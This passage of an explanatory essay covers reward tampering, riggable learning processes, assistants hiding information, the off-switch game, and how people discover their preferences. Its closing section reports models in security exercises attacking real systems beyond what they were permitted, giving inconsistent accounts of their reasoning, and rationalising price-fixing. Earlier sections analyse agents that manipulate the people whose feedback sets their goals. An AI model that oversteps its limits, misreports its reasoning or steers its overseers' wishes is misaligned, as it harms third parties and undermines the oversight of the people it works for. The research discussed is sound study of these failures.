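An agent can sometimes reverse its goal without changing the average. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has a one-half probability of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

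In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests comparing an unriggable process to a treatment with no *average* effect, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment with no effect on any individual. A drug that saves one patient for every patient it kills has no average effect on survival, but it has a large effect on those patients.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the matching process may involve strange goals. For the child who thinks all four combinations are equally likely, the matching goal when both parents would say "banker" is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ rewards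 medicine. This goal penalises success in medicine, which neither parent wanted. When the parents would disagree, the goal is an equal mixture of the two rewards. After the mother says "banker", these two goals average to exactly $R_B$, as required.

### Choosing what is worse by every goal

A riggable process can also make an agent do something worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right.

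| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if banking is the right goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if medicine is the right goal | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals. But the child expects to adopt banking after asking the mother, for a reward of 9, and medicine after asking the father, for a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice, which is certain to lose reward. They also prove that any riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

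An agent may also have a reason to stay ignorant. The post *learning and manipulating learning* adapts the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies. A program is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death, and it will accept the honest guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard is honest. If the program is 98% sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and could bring about death more easily than cake, it does better by never making the final check, or by forcing the guard to say "death" before making it.

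### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Suppose a program is told to maximise whatever goal someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The program can't affect that goal. If it is instead told to maximise the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. The problem disappears if the instructions refer to the goal someone would have put there had the designers never turned the program on. The program can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

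To apply this in general, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ that the agent need not actually follow. The right goal in each world is then the one that the original learning process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent's goal is defined as what it would have learned by following a default policy. If a robot's default policy is to ask its owner a neutral question, its goal is whatever the owner would have said in reply. The robot then gains nothing by asking a leading question instead, because a yes would be only weak evidence of that reply.

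Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with some money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor. The agent loses 0.1 with every step. The first parent it visits fixes its goal, and until then the agent gives each career a probability of one half.

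The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would say. The researchers treated her answer as correct when they scored both agents.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
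| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict what its mother will say, but it still walks to her and back because only an actual answer gives it the banker's goal. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them because asking would commit it to a goal worth only 1. It stays undecided and takes the money. When all four combinations are equally likely, it asks the father because he is nearer, and earns −0.3 whenever the parents disagree.

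Some of the counterfactual agent's advantage comes from scoring the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had been correct instead, an agent that followed the mother would have done worse in the third case. The standard agent's pointless walk in the first case is stronger evidence against it, because going straight to the money is better under both goals.

### What the remedy assumes

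The remedy works only if the designers choose a good default policy and the agent can predict what would have happened under it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent can learn to make these predictions if the causes behind people's feedback are stable and work the same way under the default policy as under the agent's actual policy. The calculations can also require a lot of computing power.

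A more serious drawback is that the agent may ignore a genuine change of mind. In the earlier example, a city's free-bus pilot helps to create support for free buses. Under the counterfactual remedy, the city would do what residents would have wanted without the pilot. But it would then also ignore what they learned by riding the buses, which was the reason for having a pilot.

Designers also have to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Even the simple rule "ask a parent" requires precise definitions of "ask" and "parent".

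An uninfluenceable learning process does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent may still seek more information and could get it by bad means, such as interrogating its user by force. A reader's comment on *learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so its learning process is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The definitions concern only how an agent gets its goal, so an agent can satisfy them and still have a bad goal.

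### When a helpful assistant hides information

An agent can also influence what people learn. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games, in which the person and the machine share a reward function. It proves that even a perfectly well-meaning assistant sometimes has a reason to limit what the person sees.

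In this model, each player sees only part of the situation. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. A signal is less informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if it is a garbled version of the other.

One reason to interfere is to pass on information. Suppose a person wants to install some software and sees a list of versions. The assistant knows which versions will work on the person's computer, but it can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list. Its best option is to hide the ones that won't work, so that the person can safely pick any that remain.

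This seems to conflict with Good's theorem, since the person does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of one action. Random gaps would make the list less informative, but a person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible. The full list doesn't contain that information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. Single acts of interference are also unnecessary if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can tell the person what it knows.

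An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job and cares a lot about the type of processor and a little about the brand. Both computers have the same type of processor, so her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one computer appear to have the other type, it learns about the preference that matters more and can use this in later decisions on her behalf. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate credences, though someone who believed the false label would be wrong about the processor.

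A third reason for an assistant to withhold information is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when the options differ more in value. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a program. A short summary tells her which is better, and a full manual also tells her by how much. The difference is equally likely to be 1 or 7, so with only the summary she expects it to be 4. With the manual she learns the actual difference, and she makes more mistakes when it is 1. At one level of reliability, her expected reward is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should show her the summary. The manual is better for people who make many more mistakes, because it makes them more reliable when the difference is 7 and they have more to lose.

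They also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one that the person could see and one that the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products, but this kept it from learning what the person knew about them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which meant making the choice itself. When the person chose more reliably, it did better by hiding fewer. Hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no information of its own, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding them.

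All of this interference benefits the person by definition, because the assistant has the right goal and behaves optimally. A real assistant might not have the right goal or behave optimally. Still, the assistant in this model can have a reason to reveal its own errors, unlike one that developers train on people's ratings. Suppose an assistant's attempt to install some software fails half the time. If the person then runs an experiment, she gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a report, she should not run the experiment. If the assistant reports failures, she can run it only when the installation worked, which gives her an expected reward of 0.5, so an assistant that shares her goal reports them.

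### Other games with private information

Private information also weakens the case for leaving an off switch alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an assistant should sometimes avoid shutdown if it knows things that the person it assists doesn't, even if that person is perfectly rational. Better communication never lowers their expected shared reward, but adding a limited channel can make the assistant defer less often, because the two can then coordinate on plans that were previously impossible.

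*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) examines what a person can infer from an AI's choice to consult them. Only the person knows the reward function, and the AI has private information about the situation. In each round, the AI either acts or asks, and the person can correct it only when it asks. If the AI's decision to ask is a credible sign of what it knows, the person should use that evidence when choosing a correction.

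The reassuring results depend on a shared reward. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an attacker deciding whether to attack a defender who may be strong or weak. An AI that knows the defender is strong has good reason to reveal this, because the attacker will then stay away. But if the AI always reveals when the defender is strong, the attacker will take its silence as a sign that the defender is weak. The paper proves that, in some games of this kind, an informed AI leaves the defender worse off on average than having no AI. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

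### Whether feedback can ever be beyond influence

The uninfluenceable ideal may seem impossible to meet because people respond to how a machine treats them. For example, an owner's answer depends on how the robot words its question, and there may be no perfectly neutral wording.

One reply is that only the goal, not the feedback, must be beyond the agent's influence. A leading question about the papers changes the owner's answer without changing what the owner wanted before the call. A robot in an assistance game treats the answer as evidence about a reward function that was fixed at the start, so it can't gain by steering the answer.

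This reply relies on the robot having a good model of how people answer. The robot can't work out that model from behaviour alone, so the designer has to supply it, as the post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* also argues. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the usual assumption, that people act almost rationally, doesn't cover feedback that the agent has distorted. A robot that wrongly believed every answer to be truthful would value the leading and neutral questions equally, at 7. It would have no incentive to mislead its owner, but it might ask the leading question because that question is shorter, and earn −1.

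The reply also fails if the agent can change the wish itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one a recommendation system shows him at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent such influence. Clickbait, for example, brings reward at once and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it.

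Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing wishes should count. They find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. The table lists five of the rules.

| Whose wishes count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
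| The person's at the start | The system may stop the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The person loses any improvement the system could have brought |
| All those the person could come to have | The system often can't do anything |

Suppose the leading question actually persuades two thirds of the owners who wanted to keep their papers. Asking it is then worth 9 by the owners' final wishes but −1 by their initial ones. The last rule in the table lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every wish the person could come to have. If an owner could come to want the papers either kept or shredded, the robot must leave the papers alone, because shredding them scores −40 by the wish to keep them.

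Serving the wishes that people would have had without the system is close to the counterfactual remedy. Carroll and colleagues show that it can still lead to harmful influence. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement. A system that serves the wishes he would have had without it will push him into poetry, where he will be miserable and wish he had never started. The rule also requires a clear definition of what it would mean for the system to do nothing, which is hard to give for a system that someone uses every day.

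Another response is to let people replace a learning process that goes wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that plans as if its way of learning will never change, so it has no reason to resist a change or bring one about. People could then switch it to a simpler process if it started to ignore real feedback. The agent is only guaranteed to be neutral about such changes under certain conditions, such as that its reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

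Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive standard exists for people whose wishes change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. The objection shows that designers can't guarantee an agent will never influence its own goal, but some designs are still better than others. A robot that adopts its owner's answer gains 2, by its own score, when it asks the leading question, whereas one that treats the answer as evidence and understands the effect of the wording loses 7. Designers can choose the second robot even if neither can ask a perfectly neutral question.

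The objection is hardest to answer when the owner has not decided. Suppose that an owner left alone has a 0.7 chance of eventually wanting the papers gone, and that the robot can raise this to 0.9 by leaving the box where the owner keeps tripping over it. If the robot's job is to serve the eventual decision, steering the owner raises its expected reward from 7 to 9, and there is no earlier wish for it to violate. The counterfactual remedy would still rule this out, by telling the robot to serve the decision the owner would have made without it. But this is a choice by the designers about which influences should count, and the robot could not have discovered it by asking the owner about the papers. (People also shape their own wants by what they choose, as "How people and AI systems differ in finding out what is wanted" discusses.)

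## How people and AI systems differ in finding out what is wanted

Many people know less about their own wishes than the robot's owner described so far. They have tastes but need to try things to discover them. An assistant may therefore be learning from someone who is still learning what they like, and whose early choices can be poor evidence of what they will like in the end.

### Tastes that people never discover

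Economists usually assume that people know their own preferences. If people instead learn them through experience, they may never discover some things they would like, because trying something new often means giving up something they already enjoy. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, mention that one of them avoided celeriac for years, then tried it and liked it. They used an online shopping game, which 646 people completed, to test how often people miss out in this way.

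In each round, participants could buy three or six items. Bread was always on sale and always worth 65 points. Ten made-up fruits were on sale only in some rounds, and each had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points. Participants didn't know these values and saw only a starting guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some participants and 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Participants received their points as money at the end.

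Only 16% of the participants who played ten rounds tried everything, compared with 50% of those who played 20. Most of the others in the 20-round group had stopped looking, since 75% of the whole group tried nothing new in the last five rounds. About a third of them had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) also conclude mathematically that people will never learn some of their tastes, because trying a new item means giving up another.

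The remaining mistakes were mostly pessimistic. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70, but the starting guesses are 80 and 60. A shopper who compares these guesses with the value of bread, which is 65, will try the first fruit and correct her guess, but she will never try the second and will keep undervaluing it by 10. In the experiment, the starting guesses were accurate on average, but by round 20 participants undervalued the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points.

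Someone who buys the same things every week may know what she likes, or may just have stopped trying anything else. Her shopping looks the same either way, so an assistant that learns by watching her cannot tell which is true.

Psychologists distinguish *directed* exploration, in which people choose an option to learn from it, from *random* exploration, in which their choices simply vary. The shopping game, a kind of bandit, provides some evidence about both. Participants with 20 rounds had longer to use what they learned, and after the first round they tried new fruits at a faster rate than those with ten. That looks like directed exploration, although a perfect planner would also have tried more in the first round, which they did not do. Much of the random variation was useless. In 21% of choices, participants bought something they had already tried even though they knew another item on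 sale was worth more. They could learn nothing from these purchases, so Delaney and colleagues treat most of them as errors.

The game assigned people their tastes and revealed each one after a single purchase, but real tastes can take longer to learn. HKUST (2015) describes experiments in which people sampled juices and perfumes. In the perfume test, people smelled scents from either one category or three, and smelled each scent either once or four times. Variety helped people learn their preferences more than repetition did. In the juice test, people with more varied experience were also better at recognising their own favourite.

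### Letting a coin decide

People may also be too reluctant to try things that matter more than fruit. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) set up a website for people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. The site tossed a virtual coin and told them either to make the change or to leave things as they were. It recorded 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

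People who made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than those who didn't. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the change made them happier, since people who quit their jobs may differ in many other ways from people who stay. The coin toss avoids this problem because those who got heads and those who got tails were alike, on average, before the toss. If the heads group ends up happier, the likely cause is the extra changes people made because of the toss.

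On important decisions, people whose coin landed on change were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people whose coin landed against it. If the first group had ended up 0.2 points happier on average, the estimated gain for each person whose decision depended on the coin would have been 0.2/0.11, or about 1.8 points. Levitt estimated a large gain from important changes, about one standard deviation after six months. The estimated gains from quitting a job and ending a relationship were both large. After two months, the estimated effect of important changes was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Smaller decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, made no measurable difference at either point.

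Undecided people who have judged their options correctly should do about equally well either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. His result fits the pessimism in the shopping game, where people undervalued what they hadn't tried. The coin toss gave no information about anyone's job or partner, but it got some people to try an alternative they had been putting off.

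The participants were unusual in that most had heard of the site through *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. Many did not complete the six-month survey. The estimate also applies only to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, which excludes happily married couples, for example.

The study also shows how poorly people predict their own behaviour. Of those who had said they were certain to change, only about 80% had done so two months after the coin came up for change, and fewer than half had after it came up against. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020), adds that people whose coin came up for change were more satisfied with their decision. This could mean that they discovered they liked their new lives, or that people come to like whatever they have chosen. The second explanation accounts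 for the difference only if changing affects people's preferences more than staying put does.

### Choices that create preferences

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly work out their own preferences by observing their own behaviour, much as they would a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it. She assumes she had a good reason and buys it again, but she may have forgotten that she was in a hurry or that the shampoo was on offer.

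*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes experiments on *choice blindness* in which Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed back the chosen picture, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked people to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that people can come to prefer the swapped-in option, at least for a short time.

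In another experiment, by Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing unconsciously between options that flashed past too quickly to see. The options were dummies, so the choices could not reflect any preference. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports that people still gave higher ratings to what they thought they had chosen. The effect disappeared when they believed a computer had chosen.

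For decades, the standard test of whether choosing changes preferences had a statistical flaw. Psychologists asked people to rate some items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell. But suppose someone rates two paintings 6 out of 10 when her real opinions are 6.4 and 5.6. She will tend to choose the first, and her second ratings may be closer to her real opinions, in which case the ratings move apart even though her preferences haven't changed.

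*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoid this flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. Choosing still changed preferences, by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, and the analysis found no sign that journals' preference for positive results explained the effect.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect of earlier choices on later ones in a large experiment with real money. They first asked people to choose between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so that chance determined whether people chose or rejected the target. They then offered the target against a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had chosen the target earlier picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

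These results are compatible because the experiments differ in two ways. The studies in the meta-analysis gave people difficult choices, whereas the first choice between lotteries was easy. A lottery's prizes and probabilities are also stated, which leaves less room for preferences to shift than with a painting or a face. Choosing may shape preferences mainly when they are vague.

Asking an undecided person the same question twice can be a weak check, because the first answer may influence the second. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.7 that the owner of some papers wants them gone, and it thinks the owner's answers are right 80% of the time. When the owner says "gone", the robot's credence rises to 0.90. It asks again the next day and gets the same answer. If the answers were independent, its credence should rise to 0.97. But if the owner is only repeating the first answer, or has come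 to believe it because they gave it, the second answer is no evidence about what they wanted before the robot asked, and the credence should stay at 0.90.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot can help someone who is still discovering their own tastes. Their example is a person trying out different ways to organise a desk. In each round, the person requests an option, and the robot carries out that option or a different one. The person then finds out how good the result was. The robot sees only the requests and its own actions, so it can learn about the person's tastes only through the requests.

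Much research on learning people's preferences from their behaviour assumes that people already know what they like and only occasionally ask for the wrong thing. This assumption makes the problem easy, because the robot can carry out whichever option the person has requested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes.

The same rule can fail forever if the person is still learning. Suppose one desk layout is always worth 0.5, while another is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. A person who first tries the second layout on a bad day will go back to the first and keep requesting it. The robot counts the requests, concludes that the person prefers the first layout, and never uses the second again, so the person never discovers that the second is better on most days. They lose an average of 0.3 per day compared with using the second layout.

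A robot that knows the person is learning can explore on their behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that it can avoid getting stuck on a worse option by carrying out every option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise following the most common request. This works if the person most often requests whatever has had the best average result so far. In another version of the game, the robot chose in each round whether to act or let the person act. After training, it tried the options evenly so that the person could learn about them, watched what the person chose, and then settled on what seemed to be the favourite. A robot trained to help someone who already knew their tastes skipped the first stage.

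The robot with the papers can make the same mistake. Suppose the owner hasn't opened the box for years, and the wish that matters is the one they would have after looking through it. As before, 70% of owners would then want the papers gone. If the robot asks before they look, all of these owners say "gone", and so do half of those who would want the papers kept, because they have forgotten what is inside. Suppose also that asking takes no effort, and looking through the box first takes the owner effort worth 2.

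| What the robot does | Value if owners already know their wishes | Value if owners have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Asks at once | 7 | 7 − 0.15 × 40 = 1 |
| Brings the box and asks after the owner has looked | 5 | 5 |

A robot that assumes the owner already knows will ask at once, because it considers looking first a waste of effort. It expects to gain 2 but loses 4.

### Why a poor learner can be easier to help

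A person who learns well alone isn't always the easiest to assist. *Win-stay-lose-shift* is a simple strategy for choosing among options that either succeed or fail. After a success, the person requests the same option again, and after a failure, they switch to another at random. Someone who uses this strategy without help never settles on one option, because even the best option sometimes fails.

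The robot can infer exactly what happened from the person's requests. If it has just carried out option A, another request for A means it succeeded, and any other request means it failed. The robot can therefore learn as much as if it saw the results itself, and can use the best bandit strategy available.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. A success was worth 1 and a failure 0. The table shows how much the robot raised or lowered the total.

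| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of how people play bandits | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model of the person, a robot helping a win-stay-lose-shift learner came within 3.5 of the total they would have earned by always choosing the best option. The best learner without help came within 3.2. In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed the person already knew their tastes was worse than no robot. (The robot lowered the total slightly for people who used the Gittins index because its training was imperfect. It could have matched their unassisted total by doing whatever they asked.)

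This is less surprising because the person's own skill matters little here. Someone could help just as much by using requests only as a code, asking for one option after every success and another after every failure. Among the strategies Chan and colleagues tested, those whose first few requests revealed more about which option was best tended to lose less with the robot's help. The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift shrinks if the robot has to let the person act to see their choice, because the person's bad choices then count toward the loss.

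The more important result for designers is that an assistant can be harmful if it assumes people already know what they want. This result is hard to act on because the paper does not show how a robot could tell which kind of learner its owner is. Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each kind of learner and never tested them with real people. A wrong guess can also do harm, since the robot trained to help users of the Gittins index made most other learners worse off. The robot trained on learners who usually pick the option with the best average so far was safer, because it helped every learner in the table except users of the Gittins index.

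### What separates a person's search from a machine's

A student who tries out a career is finding out what she herself wants, so she can settle the question by deciding that she likes the work. The robot shredding papers is trying to find out what its owner wants, and liking the result wouldn't tell it that. This difference depends on whose goal it is rather than on what the agent is made of. A person who sorts a dead neighbour's papers for the family has the same problem as the robot, and may also have to ask someone.

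The student also gets better evidence. She feels bored or absorbed at work every day, while the robot has to rely on what its owner says and does. Her advantage is limited, though. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made, and the shopper with the shampoo inferred her preference from her own behaviour, as an observer would. Feelings are most useful during an experience, and much less useful when someone has to remember it or predict the next one.

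Trying things can also change what the student wants, as research on transformative experience and aspiration suggests, and the act of choosing may change it further. If the robot shreds a box, it may revise its credences, but its job is still to do what the owner wants. That makes it a steadier observer than the student, who may end up judging her trial year by values she acquired during it. Any change of goal therefore happens in the owner, and the robot can cause it without noticing.

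Finally, the student bears most of the harm if her experiment goes wrong. An owner may throw away an old letter to see whether they miss it, but the robot may not, because the loss would be the owner's. The evidence that people experiment too little suggests that an assistant could do some good by proposing experiments. It should propose low-stakes, reversible ones and let the owner decide. For example, it could offer to put the box in the attic for a month.

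### People and language models as questioners

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models on a version of the game Battleship. One player, the captain, tries to sink ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. Each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, which a partner who can see the ships answers. The captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game. The researchers recorded 126 games played by 42 people, then had three models play captain on the same boards.

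People asked about eight questions per game, several of them early, and saved some for later. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, also asked about eight. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, used nearly all 15 questions allowed, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. About 15% of GPT-4o's questions and 19% of Llama-4-Scout's could reveal nothing new, a mistake that people and GPT-5 rarely made. GPT-5 played at least as well as the average person.

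Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models a program that generated many possible arrangements of the ships and chose whichever of a model's suggested questions would remove the most uncertainty. This made the questions more informative but barely improved play, because the models didn't make good use of the answers. The program helped much more when it also chose the shots and decided when to ask.

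The program compared the best available shot's chance of hitting with the chance it could expect after a question, multiplied by 0.95 to discourage delay. If the best shot had a 40% chance of hitting and a question would raise that to 50%, asking would score 47.5%, so the captain should ask. With this help, both weaker models beat people in about 82% of comparisons on the same board and beat GPT-5 in about two thirds.

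People were better than most of the 15 models tested at answering questions, especially those that depended on the conversation so far. For example, the answer to "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" depends on which ship "it" refers to. People answered 92% of such questions correctly, almost the same as for simpler ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73% on simpler questions to 60% on these, and the best model reached 87%. An assistant that must work out what its owner means faces many questions that depend on earlier conversation.

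All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The game also leaves out the main difficulty of an uncertain objective, because every captain knew that the goal was to sink the ships and saw after each shot whether it had hit. The results show that a model can be good at asking about the world, but not whether it would ask what its user wanted. In the tests of REVOIR, small reasoning models asked users fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning, so skill at one kind of question may not guarantee skill at the other.

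### What a model can report about its own reasons

Designers could ask a model what it is pursuing, but its answers can be unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes an example. In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a real company's database.

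In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed the package, for instance, it treated the scanners as part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly treated only 1% of it that way during the incident.

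Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a message stating that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

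Its answers to direct questions were also inconsistent. It admitted possible harm in 13% of cases when asked in the ordinary way and in 27% when told that its answer was private. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, though nothing new had happened. Some actions are worth taking despite a 5% chance of harm, and the robot should shred papers at a credence of 0.95. But an action that gains 10 if all goes well isn't worth a 5% risk of losing more than 190, and breaking into strangers' computers could easily do that much harm relative to the value of finishing an exercise.

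Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack.

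The case is about uncertainty over facts rather than over a goal. Mythos 5 had a clear task, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing anything else. The incidents show that a model can treat an open question as settled and then interpret later evidence to fit, but they don't show that models have hidden goals or would misjudge what a user wants. A robot that had started to shred could similarly misinterpret its owner's shouts to fit what it already believed.

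In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

What a model says about its values can also differ from what it does. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to engage in it during a business simulation. Similarly, Levitt's participants often failed to make changes they had said they were certain to make, and people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. This similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same, but it is a reason to check what both models and people say against what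 they do. Researchers can also return a model to the moment before a decision, change one piece of evidence and see what it does, which they can't do with a person.
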